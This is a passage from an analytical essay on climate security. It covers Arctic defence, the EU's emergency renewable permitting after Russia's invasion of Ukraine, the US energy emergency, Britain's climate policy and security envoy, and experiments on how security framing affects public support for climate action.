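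Some of the latest spending has even less to do with climate. High North News' *Denmark to Strengthen Arctic Defense by DKK 27,4 Billion* reports that in October 2025 Denmark announced 27.4 billion kroner (about $4.3 billion) for Arctic defence, including patrol aircraft and ships. In February 2026 Denmark, Greenland and the Faroe Islands signed a defence memorandum with Canada, which DefenseMirror's *Denmark Signs Defense Cooperation Agreement with Canada, Greenland* (2026) interprets as a response to Trump's threats. If that is right, Denmark was arming partly to show the United States that it could defend Greenland, which Trump wanted.

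The Arctic is weak evidence that climate security language militarises a region, because the Russian government never adopted that language in any serious way and the Trump administration rejects it. It is better evidence of how national security institutions respond to the physical effects of warming, whatever words they use. They asked who would control the new routes and how to keep rivals out. Except in the American strategy of 2022, they showed little interest in preserving the ice.

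### The Arctic Council

Arctic governments once had a place to discuss that. In 1996 the eight countries with Arctic territory, including Russia and the United States, set up the Arctic Council to work on the environment and sustainable development, with seats for Indigenous organisations. They kept military security out of its mandate. Through the Council they negotiated binding agreements on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. In 2017 they set a joint goal of cutting their soot emissions by at least 25 to 33 percent from 2013 levels by 2025. The goal was modest and covered only one pollutant, but neither the Security Council nor NATO ever agreed on a common emissions target for its members.

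The Council's members were divided over climate change before the war in Ukraine. At their 2019 meeting in Finland, the ministers failed for the first time to issue a joint declaration, because the United States would not accept a reference to climate change. In a speech there, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, welcomed the trade routes that shrinking ice would open and called the region an arena for competition.

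In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council stopped attending its meetings, which Russia was chairing at the time. They later resumed projects that did not involve Russia, and in 2024 the Council's working groups began to meet again online with Russian participation. Denmark, in cooperation with Greenland, took over as chair in May 2025 and was chair while Trump was threatening to annex the island. The Council has survived, but many Western scientists have lost access to research stations in Russia, which has about half of the Arctic's coastline.

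## Energy security in Europe and the United States

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe lost most of its Russian gas. In 2021 Russia had supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. In the summer of 2022 the price of gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, roughly fifteen times its usual level. In 2023 Russian pipelines delivered around 20 billion cubic metres, some 110 billion less than before the invasion. Europe had lost its energy security, meaning reliable and affordable energy and especially freedom from dependence on hostile suppliers. The ministers who responded, unlike generals and Security Council diplomats, controlled energy taxes, subsidies and building permits. Their response is the best evidence so far that a security argument can speed up mitigation.

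### REPowerEU

The European Commission outlined its plan, REPowerEU, two weeks after the invasion and published it in full on 18 May 2022. The aim was to end imports of Russian fossil fuels well before 2030 by saving energy, buying gas elsewhere and building renewable power faster. The Commission estimated this would require €210 billion of extra investment by 2027, including about €10 billion for gas pipelines and terminals and up to €2 billion for oil supply. Most of the rest would go toward reducing fossil fuel use.

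The Commission also wanted renewables to supply 45 percent of the EU's energy by 2030, up from the 32 percent the law then required. In 2023 the European Parliament and national governments agreed on 42.5 percent, with 45 percent as an aspiration.

The war did not cause the whole increase. The Commission had proposed 40 percent in July 2021, seven months before the invasion, as part of a package of climate laws, and national governments were still insisting on 40 percent in June 2022. The security argument probably added two or three percentage points, and it may also have kept governments from bargaining the target below 40.

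### How the emergency procedure worked

A developer could wait up to nine years for permission to build a wind farm. The Commission proposed faster permits in May 2022, but under the EU's ordinary procedure the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree on the same text, which took them until October 2023. In the autumn of 2022, EU leaders asked the Commission to use Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union instead.

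As Mańko explains in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, Article 122 lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without involving Parliament. The Council needs a qualified majority (55 percent of member countries with 65 percent of the population). The article covers economic difficulties and lists energy shortages as an example. The Commission proposed an emergency regulation on 9 November, ministers agreed on it on 19 December, and the Council adopted it three days later. The process took six weeks, compared with seventeen months for the May proposals.

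In the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2577* (2022), ministers accused Russia of the "weaponisation" of its gas and described renewable energy as "a defence against Russia's actions". They mentioned climate change as one of several other benefits. They then set deadlines for projects that developers could finish quickly:

| Project | Longest time for a permit |
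|---|---|
| Solar panels on buildings and other structures | 3 months |
| Solar systems of up to 50 kilowatts | 1 month, after which silence counts as approval |
| Heat pumps | 1 month, or 3 months if they draw heat from the ground |
| Replacing old turbines or panels with more powerful ones | 6 months |

Two other provisions mattered more for large wind farms. EU nature law allows a project to harm protected species or habitats only under strict conditions, usually including an overriding public interest. Developers had to argue this for each project until 30 December 2022, when authorities had to start presuming that renewable projects met the condition, unless there was clear evidence of major damage that could not be reduced or compensated for. Governments could also designate areas for wind farms or power lines, assess the environmental effects of each area once, and exempt projects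 there from individual impact assessments and species surveys. In return, developers had to protect the species affected or pay into a conservation programme.

Climate policy has rarely come closer to the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization. Ministers named an enemy, and most governments accepted the claim and set aside rules that would otherwise have applied. They did this to protect the EU's energy supply and economy.

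Maastricht University's legal analysis *Constitutional challenges of tackling the energy crisis at the EU level* objects that European and national parliaments play no role in decisions under Article 122 and that the transparency rules for lawmaking do not apply. The Council used the article for five energy regulations in 2022 alone, and in July 2023 the European Parliament asked the Council and the Commission to limit its use. BirdLife, a conservation group, complained that local communities had less say in planning. CAN Europe, a network of climate groups, said that one government had used the regulation as a model for exempting nine hydropower plants from environmental assessment.

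These complaints resemble Wæver's warning that the security label cuts debate short. But the emergency rules were temporary, running for 18 months, with some extended by the Council until June 2025. The renewables law that Parliament had debated in the ordinary way then dealt with many of the same issues, without the most exceptional measures.

### How much of the change came from policy

EU countries installed more than 45 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2023, more than in all of 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2023). Annual additions then levelled off at about 65 gigawatts. In 2025, for the first time, wind and solar produced more of the EU's electricity than fossil fuels did.

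The Commission admitted it was hard to isolate the regulation's contribution, because high energy prices, weather and national subsidies had also played a part. The contribution was probably small for rooftop solar. Of the twelve governments that commented on the rooftop solar rules, seven already required no special permit for small installations, at least under certain conditions. Households were buying panels because electricity had become expensive.

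Onshore wind in Germany is better evidence. Only three of the fourteen governments that commented on the exemption for designated areas had used it, and Germany was the main one. Its authorities approved a record 5.2 gigawatts of onshore wind in the first nine months of 2023, then about 14 gigawatts in 2024 and more than 20 in 2025. The association of European grid operators thought the exemption could save seven months on average for most qualifying German power lines. Still, the coalition that took office in December 2021 had already promised to treat renewables as a matter of public interest and to get 80 percent of Germany's electricity from them by 2030. Construction also lags far behind the permits, with only about 5 gigawatts of new onshore turbines in 2025.

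The EU's gas use fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that demand fell by some 55 billion cubic metres in 2022 and attributed about a third of this to mild weather. Industry used around a quarter less gas, and roughly half of that saving came from factories that were producing less. Fertiliser makers, for example, shut down ammonia plants and imported ammonia instead, which moved the emissions abroad. Governments had also asked for voluntary savings of 15 percent. Many people turned down their heating, but nobody can tell how much of this was because of the appeal and how much because of their bills.

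According to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026), the wind and solar capacity added since 2021 displaced about 14 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025. That is around 4 percent of the EU's annual use, and companies would have built some of that capacity without the war.

The EU's net emissions fell by about 8 percent in 2023, an unusually large drop. Coal plants ran much less, and French nuclear reactors and southern European dams recovered from a very bad year. Net emissions then fell by about 2.5 percent in 2024 and 1.6 percent in 2025, according to the European Environment Agency's *Trends and projections*. On another official measure, emissions rose by 1 percent in 2025, as Weise reports in *EU greenhouse gas emissions rose in 2025, data shows* (2026). That measure leaves out the carbon that forests absorb and includes what European airlines and ships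 emit abroad. Renewables supplied about a quarter of the EU's energy in 2024, and their share would have to grow more than twice as fast as it has since 2021 to reach 42.5 percent by 2030.

On this evidence, the security argument raised the target a little, sped up permitting where governments used the new powers, and probably helped protect climate policy when high bills might have turned voters against it. High prices and mild weather caused most of the fall in gas demand.

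### New gas terminals, coal and long contracts

Governments also looked for other fossil fuels because they feared shortages. Before the war, Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until ships can carry it. In May 2022 its parliament passed a law that let floating terminals skip an environmental impact assessment, several months before wind farms gained a similar exemption. The law allows LNG terminals to import natural gas until the end of 2043. The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven in December 2022. Across the EU, import capacity for LNG grew by about 70 billion cubic metres between 2022 and 2024.

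Most of the LNG replaced Russian pipeline gas, so the terminals did not stop gas use from falling. But cooling and shipping gas takes energy, and methane leaks along the way, so gas that arrives by tanker often does more harm to the climate than the same amount from a pipeline.

The return to coal was brief. Germany allowed reserve coal plants back onto the market until March 2024, and coal-fired generation in the EU rose by about 7 percent in 2022, partly because many French reactors were out of service. In 2023 coal-fired generation fell by about a quarter, to well below its prewar level.

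Some of Europe's new gas contracts run past 2050, when EU law requires net-zero emissions. QatarEnergy agreed in 2022 to supply Germany for at least 15 years, and in 2023 it signed 27-year contracts to supply the Netherlands, France and Italy through Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni. Deliveries were due to start in 2026. In July 2025 the European Commission also told the United States that Europeans intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028, far more than they had been buying.

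Governments also set aside more than €600 billion to shield households and companies from high prices. Some of this paid for cuts in fuel taxes, which reduced the incentive to save fuel. Some of the money for REPowerEU came from selling emission allowances earlier than planned, which tends to lower the price companies pay to pollute.

### Why this fear led to mitigation

The Pentagon, the Security Council and European border agencies worried about consequences of warming, such as flooded bases, wars and migration. Emission cuts would reduce those dangers only slowly, and only if many countries made them. In 2022, by contrast, Europeans feared depending on Russia for gas, and using less gas reduced that dependence directly.

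A country shares the climate benefit of a new wind farm with the rest of the world, but it keeps the whole benefit of importing less gas, so the free-rider problem mostly disappears.

Under the same reasoning, however, a fuel's origin matters but its carbon emissions do not, so Norwegian gas and German lignite are both clearly acceptable. Most European countries have little oil or gas of their own, so producing more energy at home mainly means wind, solar and nuclear power. A government with plenty of oil, gas and coal could use the same argument to promote them.

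### The American energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14156 he accused hostile foreign actors of having "weaponized our reliance on foreign energy", much as EU ministers had accused Russia. The order defines energy as crude oil, natural gas and the liquids that come with it, refined petroleum products, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, which leaves out wind and sunlight.

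Two further orders aimed to expand energy production on federal land and revive the coal industry (both reprinted in Public Justice's *Addendum*, 2026). A separate order promoted oil and gas drilling in Alaska, including the Arctic. On his first day Trump also stopped federal agencies from approving new wind projects. The Interior Department then gave its staff 14 days for environmental reviews of energy projects that had usually taken about a year, and 28 days for the fullest reviews, which had often taken two years or more. It approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before its owner was due to close it, and has since given similar orders to other plants.

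Supporters of the emergency say the United States needs far more electricity. The Nebraska Attorney General, in a brief by states that back the order, argues that the country's geopolitical power is at stake. Demand for electricity is rising, and the grid may come under strain in some regions. But then it makes little sense for the order to leave out wind and solar, which companies can often build faster than gas plants. The states that oppose the order also point out, in the California Attorney General's *Amended Complaint*, that American energy production was at a record high when Trump signed it.

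Fifteen states sued in May 2025. The Washington State Attorney General, who leads the case, says agencies previously used emergency procedures only for real emergencies such as hurricanes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In January 2026 the states added the Interior Department to the case, accusing it of skipping reviews for fossil fuels while adding them for wind and solar, according to E&E News' *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA*. In March the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the alleged harms speculative. The judge had not ruled on that request by the summer, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order (Washington v. Trump, W.D. Wash. 2:25-cv-00869)*. In October 2025 a judge in Montana dismissed a separate case by 22 young people, ruling that they lacked standing to sue, and they appealed.

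Court challenges to the government have gone better when it blocked wind power. In December 2025 Judge Patti Saris found the freeze on wind permits "arbitrary and capricious", a ruling the administration is challenging, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry website. Two weeks later the Interior Department halted work on five offshore wind farms already under construction, citing classified findings about national security. Within six weeks, judges had allowed work to resume on all five.

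A president can declare such an emergency alone, whereas the EU's emergency regulation needed the votes of most national governments. In February 2025, the US Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the emergency. Kranz (2026) notes in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* that the declaration has attracted less attention than Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs and deploy the National Guard.

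Its effect on emissions has probably been small so far. American emissions rose by about 2.4 percent in 2025, but analysts mostly blamed a cold winter, growing demand for electricity and higher gas prices that made coal more competitive. Solar panels and batteries still made up most of the new generating capacity that year. The tax law that Congress passed through the ordinary legislative process in July 2025, which phases out subsidies for wind and solar, will probably have a larger effect.

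### Climate policy as a threat to a way of life

The emergency also fits an argument that McLaren and Corry described two years earlier, in which climate policy, climate protesters and migrants all threaten a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. They trace the argument to George H. W. Bush's insistence, around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. A recent example is Trump's order on expanding energy production, in which he promised to protect Americans' "freedom to choose from a variety of goods and appliances", including gas stoves and shower heads.

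McLaren and Corry's main evidence concerns laws against protest. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protests, many with direct support from oil and gas companies. After an Australian court jailed a climate activist for blocking traffic, Dominic Perrottet, the premier of New South Wales, said that protesters who "put our way of life at risk" should be punished severely. Such statements show how politicians justified these laws, but they are weaker evidence of why legislators passed them, since blocked roads annoy voters whatever the cause, and McLaren and Corry acknowledge that climate activists were not the only targets.

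They also expect governments that think this way to prefer what they call promissory measures, which offer security later and ask little of people now. They put much of Europe's response to the loss of Russian gas in this category, estimating two to three years for an LNG terminal, three to five for new gas production and ten to fifteen for a nuclear plant. The Wilhelmshaven terminal took less than ten months, so they were too pessimistic about terminals. They say little about the emergency permits, an exceptional security measure that served mitigation.

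But their argument helps explain where European governments stopped. They introduced no petrol rationing, and several cut fuel taxes. Some limited the temperature in public buildings. Wind farms and solar parks could replace Russian gas without most people having to do anything, but replacing gas heating required households to act. In 2023 the German government tried to phase out new gas boilers, a plan that would have reduced gas imports for decades. Newspapers and opposition parties attacked it as an intrusion into people's homes, and the coalition weakened it. Heat pump sales in Europe rose by 39 percent in 2022 but fell in each of the next two years as gas became cheaper and some governments cut subsidies.

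### The 2026 shock

A second crisis began on 28 February 2026 with the war in Iran, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil and LNG. Iran also attacked energy facilities in Qatar, which was due to begin long-term gas deliveries to Europe that year. *The EU must make the Hormuz crisis a turning point*, published by the Centre for European Reform in November, reports that LNG grew from about 20 percent of the EU's gas imports in early 2021 to almost half by the second quarter of 2026. European countries had many more suppliers than in 2022, but they still paid the world price. By late August they faced nearly €41 billion in extra fossil fuel costs (Euronews, *EU countries face nearly €41bn in extra fossil fuel costs*, 2026). On 27 October their gas stores were 75 percent full, compared with 91 percent in October 2022.

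The Commission again used the crisis to promote clean energy. It allowed governments to exceed the EU's spending limits by up to 0.3 percent of national income a year and 0.6 percent in total from 2026 to 2028. A country with an income of €500 billion could spend an extra €3 billion over that period. The extra money must go towards reducing dependence on fossil fuels, so governments cannot use it simply to lower bills. This condition is stricter than those the EU placed on most of the support in 2022.

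National governments took a mix of measures. France offered taxi drivers grants for electric vehicles, and officials elsewhere checked petrol stations for price gouging, according to The Irish Times' *‘No silver bullet’* (2026). Greenpeace accused the EU of "deep incoherence", according to Euronews' *Greenpeace says energy measures waste a unique opportunity* (2026). Salvador (2026) offers a more sympathetic explanation in *Middle East energy shock drives renewables push and fossil-fuel safeguards*, arguing that emergency stocks and replacement cargoes cover an immediate shortage while renewables take years to build. However, a replacement cargo can lead to a 27-year contract.

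The war also exposed a weakness in the American argument. The United States produces more oil and gas than any other country, which protects it well against a supplier that stops delivering. But oil sells on a world market, so American drivers pay more when the price rises, however much their own country produces. Electric cars would protect drivers better, but Trump's order on energy production aimed partly to remove rules that encouraged people to buy them.

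So far the new shock has had little visible effect on European emissions. They were 0.5 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter of the war, according to Eurostat's *EU economy greenhouse gas emissions* (2026). After the 2022 shock, the largest fall did not come until 2023.

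## Britain: security language alongside falling emissions

Britain has cut its greenhouse gas emissions more than almost any other large economy, and its government has been one of the most frequent advocates of the security case for climate action. Margaret Beckett brought climate change to the Security Council in 2007, and Parliament passed a strict climate law the next year. The security case is probably not the main reason for the law or the cuts, because emissions had been falling since the early 1990s and the law's advocates relied mainly on economics and science.

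### Where the cuts came from

Britain's greenhouse gas emissions fell 54 percent between 1990 and 2024, from about 800 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 371 million. By 2008 they were already about a fifth below their 1990 level. Margaret Thatcher's government had privatised the electricity industry, and the new companies built gas-fired power stations because these were cheap and North Sea gas was plentiful. A modern gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant. Methane emissions fell as coal mines closed and a landfill tax reduced the amount of rotting waste, and chemical companies began to destroy the nitrous oxide they had been releasing. Cost explains most of this early fall, and security concerns played no visible part.

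Emissions then fell about twice as fast. Roughly half of the drop since 2008 came from power stations. Coal supplied around 40 percent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after the last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed in September 2024. European rules on sulphur and other pollutants pushed the oldest coal plants to shut. From 2013 the Treasury charged power companies a carbon tax on top of the European carbon price, which soon made coal more expensive to burn than gas. Subsidies paid for wind farms, and renewables supplied about half of the country's electricity by 2024. People and factories also used less power.

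Some of Britain's emissions moved abroad with its factories. The fall since 1990 is considerably smaller if one counts what other countries emit to make goods for British buyers. Emissions from cars, farms and home heating have changed much less than those from electricity.

### The case for the Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed Britain to cutting emissions to 80 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. It also requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", after taking advice from an independent Climate Change Committee.

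The environmental group Friends of the Earth began the campaign for the law in 2005, and more than 400 MPs signed a motion in favour. David Cameron, who was trying to change the Conservative Party's image, backed the idea in September 2006, seven months before Beckett's debate in New York. The following month Nicholas Stern, an economist at the Treasury, published his review of the economics of climate change. He estimated that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of losing at least 5 percent of the world's income every year, and perhaps 20 percent, while stabilising greenhouse gases would cost about 1 percent. He recommended a price on carbon, support for new technology and help for people to save energy.

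Stern mentioned mass migration and the danger of conflict in West Africa, the Nile Basin and Central Asia, but only as side points. His critics, such as the American economist William Nordhaus, mostly attacked his discount rate, which determines how much a loss in the next century counts today.

Ministers had a security argument available. In March 2008, while the bill was before Parliament, Gordon Brown's government published Britain's first National Security Strategy, which described climate change as potentially the greatest challenge to global stability. But the main disputes over the bill were about the size of the target, whether to include aviation and shipping, and how many of the cuts Britain could buy from other countries. The bill started with a target of 60 percent. In October, two weeks after becoming climate secretary, Ed Miliband raised it to 80 percent on the committee's advice,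 which was based on newer science about the dangers of warming. Only a handful of MPs voted against the bill.

Section 10 of the Act also lists what ministers and the committee must consider when they set a carbon budget. The list covers scientific knowledge, technology, the economy and the competitiveness of particular industries, public finances, fuel poverty, energy supplies, and circumstances in the rest of the world, but not national security.

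Later decisions followed the same pattern. In 2011 the cabinet split over the fourth carbon budget because the business secretary, Vince Cable, feared for British industry. In 2019, after a UN scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, MPs agreed without a vote to replace the 80 percent target with net zero. The committee had advised that net zero would cost 1 to 2 percent of national income in 2050, the same share Parliament had accepted for the old target.

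Energy security mattered more than national security, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. Boris Johnson's government published an energy security strategy in April 2022 that aimed for up to 50 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2030. It also promised new licences for North Sea oil and gas.

Security language may have helped in ways that are hard to see, for example by reassuring Conservatives who distrusted environmentalists. But Cameron had committed his party to cutting emissions before ministers used such language much, and they used it mostly abroad, to press other governments. Economic arguments were stronger at home, though they can also be used against climate policy. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, saying it made energy more expensive.

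### The ecosystem assessment

Around the same time, Britain's intelligence analysts made a security case about the loss of species and habitats, but the government was slow to publish it. The Times reported in October 2025 that the prime minister's office had vetoed publication at the last minute because officials thought the findings were too negative, according to *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026). Murray, in *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks*, adds that insiders reportedly disliked a warning that tropical deforestation could raise British food prices.

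The government published a 14-page version on 20 January 2026, after a freedom of information request from the think tank Green Alliance. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, points out that ministers held no launch and that the news that day was mostly about Davos and Greenland. The environment department issued the document, but the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who approve intelligence assessments for ministers, reportedly wrote it.

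The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems (accessible version)* (2026) names six regions whose collapse would matter most to Britain, including the Amazon, the Congo Basin, and the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia. It describes a "realistic possibility", which in British intelligence usage means a 40 to just under 50 percent chance, that the reefs would start to collapse from 2030 and the rainforests from 2050. Its confidence is high for the biological trends, moderate for the human costs and lower for security risks such as conflict, although those risks were the reason for writing an intelligence assessment.

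The analysts treated disruption to the food supply as the main danger to Britain, which imports 40 percent of its food and lacks the land to feed everyone on present diets. They recommended a more resilient food system and called protecting and restoring ecosystems "easier, cheaper and more reliable" than new technology. Their only comment on emissions was that the world would also have to meet the Paris target of 1.5°C. Still, forests store carbon, so their advice addressed a cause of warming more directly than the Pentagon's plans for its bases did.

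Days later The Times reported that it had seen a longer version. The analysts reportedly warned in it that migration driven by damage in the Congo and the Himalayas could lead to "more polarised and populist politics in the UK", that NATO might be drawn into fights over food in Russia and Ukraine, and that tension between China, India and Pakistan could end in nuclear war. In June 2026 Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee asked for the longer text. The government replied that it had withheld nothing from the committee and would not comment on press reports about internal work.

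Governments rarely publish intelligence assessments, and they have ordinary diplomatic reasons to leave out speculation about a war between India and Pakistan. Withholding a forecast about populism at home is harder to justify. In *Ecological security*, Smith (2026), a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds the published text blunt enough and objects more to how grudgingly ministers released it.

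Wæver had worried that leaders would call something a security matter to gain power. In this case intelligence officials raised the alarm, and the prime minister's office apparently saw it only as a problem. Calling it a security matter led to no extraordinary measures, and campaigners had to use an ordinary transparency law to get even the short version.

### Miliband's speech

Keir Starmer's government began to change course before he left office. On 26 June 2026 Katie White, the climate minister, announced a taskforce of security, military and academic experts to find the most serious risks and the gaps in existing plans, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches taskforce to strengthen climate security* (2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and moved Miliband from the energy department to the Foreign Office.

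On 21 September, in New York, Miliband said that climate breakdown should concern "the generals, not just the green campaigners". In *What climate security means now*, Miliband (2026) recalled that when he was climate secretary in 2008, people treated climate change as a peripheral environmental issue, separate from economic growth and energy security. His memory is only partly right, because Stern had written his review for the Treasury, the government had put climate change into its security strategy, and Miliband himself ran a new Department of Energy and Climate Change, which Brown had created to join the two subjects.

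Miliband concluded that governments should include climate and nature in their threat assessments, get better at handling shocks such as failed harvests, and cut emissions, which he called in some ways the most important point. Two days later Britain announced £331 million for food, water and forests in poorer countries. Burnham added an envoy in November.

| Measure | Purpose | Earlier history |
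|---|---|---|
| Climate and nature in threat assessments | Risk assessment | The 2008 Act already required a climate risk assessment every five years |
| Expert taskforce | Risk assessment | Announced in June 2026 |
| Early warning and disaster insurance | Resilience | Britain funded both in 2023 |
| £331 million for food, water and ecosystems | Resilience, some emission cuts | Existing fund that Britain has long supported |
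| £400 million loan for tropical forests | Emission cuts | Announced on 3 September 2026 |
| 87 percent cut in emissions by 2040 | Emission cuts | The Climate Change Committee proposed it in February 2025 |
| Clean electricity by 2030 | Emission cuts | Labour policy since 2022 |
| Envoy for climate security | Risk assessment, resilience | New in November 2026 |

None of the emission cuts was new. The 87 percent target came from the procedure in the 2008 Act, and the clean power plan came from Labour's promise of lower bills and less dependence on imported gas. Britain had already announced its forest loan, according to WRI's *UK Invests in Tropical Forest Forever Facility, Boosting Momentum* (2026). The loan supports a scheme, launched the year before, that pays countries to keep their forests standing.

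The £331 million also looks routine. Reuters, in Volcovici (2026), *UK pledges £331 million to address climate-linked security risks*, reports that it will go to the Global Environment Facility, through which governments fund environmental projects around the world. It is probably Britain's contribution to the budget the facility agreed that summer for 2026 to 2030, described in Global Government Forum's *Countries approve US$3.9bn funding package for environmental projects worldwide*. Britain pledged about £330 million to the previous round, so the new sum would be smaller after inflation. The early warning systems and drought insurance resemble a £20 million package from December 2023, which ReliefWeb lists in detail.

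Like the Pentagon, Miliband has so far used security language mainly to describe existing policies, but his include large emission cuts. He may need the security argument more than he did in 2008, because the Conservatives now want to repeal the law he took through Parliament. A voter who doubts that wind farms lower bills might still care about food supplies.

### The envoy

Burnham named Madeleine Alessandri, a former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, special representative for climate security on 12 November 2026, at the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Agence France-Presse quotes her plan to improve understanding of climate threats, "build resilience" and prepare better (*UK appoints 'climate security' envoy, a world first*, Muser Press, 2026). She did not mention emissions.

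The post is not as new as that headline suggests. Neil Morisetti, a rear admiral, became Britain's climate and energy security envoy in 2009. He later served as William Hague's climate representative and ranked the threat from climate change with terrorism and cyber-attacks, according to BusinessGreen's *Climate change poses grave threat to security, says UK envoy*. A different official, the special representative for climate, is responsible for emissions. That official works on clean energy diplomacy and reports to both the foreign and energy secretaries. The government extended the post in June, according to its *UK Special Representative for Climate* (2026). The Pentagon divides the work in a similar way, but in Britain a law supports the people responsible for emissions.

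James Dyke, an Earth system scientist, sees some good in having climate change represented at the top of government. But in *When it comes to climate security be careful what you wish for* (Dyke, 2026), he expects that treating it as a security issue will bring tighter borders, armed forces sent to secure water, and harsher policing of protests over food prices. He calls the result "derailment risk", because the damage from warming would use up the money and attention needed to stop it. He published these predictions when the post was one day old. Greenpeace welcomed the appointment but criticised Burnham's recent approval of drilling at a North Sea gas field.

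The clearest case of money moving from climate work to defence in Britain happened without any talk of climate as a security issue. In February 2025 Starmer announced that he would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for rearmament in response to Russia. Britain funds its help for poorer countries' climate projects out of the aid budget, and Agarwal (2026) criticises the shrinking contribution in *Reduced fiscal effort, tall claims*, written for the charity Save the Children. If Alessandri can persuade the Treasury that a harvest in Brazil matters to British security too, she might win some of that money back, though it would go mostly to resilience and forests.

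## Experiments on security messages and public opinion

Miliband's appeal in New York assumed that people who ignore environmental arguments will respond to security ones. American campaigners had hoped so for years. In 2010 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz, working with the Environmental Defense Fund, concluded that security ranked above every other reason for supporting cap and trade, a scheme that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Climate change ranked near the bottom, according to Viewpoint Vancouver's *Climate Change* (2010). But research on which arguments people like does not show whether hearing one changes their minds.

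In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts about the same problem, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be a coincidence must come from the texts.

### Hope and anger

In December 2010, Teresa Myers and her colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans in an early test of climate messages, published in 2012. They sorted people into six groups, from the "Alarmed", who want action on climate change, to the "Dismissive", who reject the idea that it is happening. Each person read one article of about 610 words on the risks of climate change to either the environment, public health or national security, and on the benefits of acting. Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry.

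Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the security article the least, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the health group, 57 percent marked a passage about redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport as hopeful. The security article produced the most anger, particularly among the Dismissive and the milder "Doubtful", the conservative-leaning groups it was supposed to win over. One of the two sentences that angered them most reported that the Pentagon's latest Quadrennial Defense Review had called global warming a "key issue". Myers and her colleagues suspected that these readers felt someone was using a cause they cared about to promote one they rejected.

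The sample had only 161 Dismissive people, so probably about 50 of them read the security article. The Alarmed also found it the most infuriating of the three articles, perhaps because they were angry about the danger itself. A reader's anger at a sentence is weak evidence of which policies that reader will support.

### Agreement without more support

Later researchers asked about policy directly. For *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (2016), McCright, Charters and colleagues gave each of 1,591 Americans one of ten versions of a news article. They recruited the participants in early 2014 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Every version mentioned calls to cut emissions. Some added about 300 words on why cutting them would be good for national security, the economy, public health or, in Christian terms, God's creation. Half of the ten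 versions also included 142 words of standard arguments from climate change deniers.

The researchers asked how emission cuts would affect national security, on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). People who had read the security article answered one point higher than the control group, or 0.66 points higher if their version included the denial passage. But the article had no detectable effect on support for the cuts.

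The denial passage had a clearer effect on support for cuts, also measured on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimated that it lowered support by about 0.64 points among extremely conservative readers and hardly changed it among extremely liberal ones.

*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) found that a security message did not significantly change how important people thought climate policy was. The message was a paragraph in the Pentagon's style that warned of hunger, disease and disputes over refugees, and ended with a promise that the Defense Department would adapt. It did not mention emissions. The experiment collected 1,053 usable responses in March 2015 from seven groups of about 150 people. The control group, which read nothing, rated the importance of climate policy at 7.14 out of 10.

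Republicans who read a paragraph that named its official source rated climate policy 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group did. This happened whether the source was the Pentagon, the UN refugee agency or the National Academy of Sciences, and the drop was largest for the Academy. The official label therefore seems to have lowered ratings more than the subject of security did, although each group probably had only a few dozen Republicans.

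Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, doubt that changing the argument helps. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans, they compared the usual argument, that climate policy reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments about the economy, community life and health. They did not test a security argument. The differences in support for government policies, intentions to change personal behaviour and willingness to act as environmental citizens were very small and not statistically significant, even among sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath think most people have already heard so many claims about climate change that one more text makes little difference. They advise campaigners, who have limited time, money and public attention, to keep climate risk as the main argument.

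### A soldier's opinion piece

The most encouraging result for the security argument comes from Motta, Ralston and Spindel's *A call to arms for climate change* (2021). They reasoned that conservatives trust soldiers, and that a soldier's concern about the climate would be surprising enough to be convincing. In May 2019 they recruited 1,702 American adults, roughly matched to the population by age, sex, race, education, income and region. Four groups each read a different short opinion piece, by either a climate scientist or an Army soldier with ten years' service, about either the environment or national security. A fifth group read about the history of baseball. People spent an average of 73 seconds on the page.

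The table gives the estimates for the most conservative participants.

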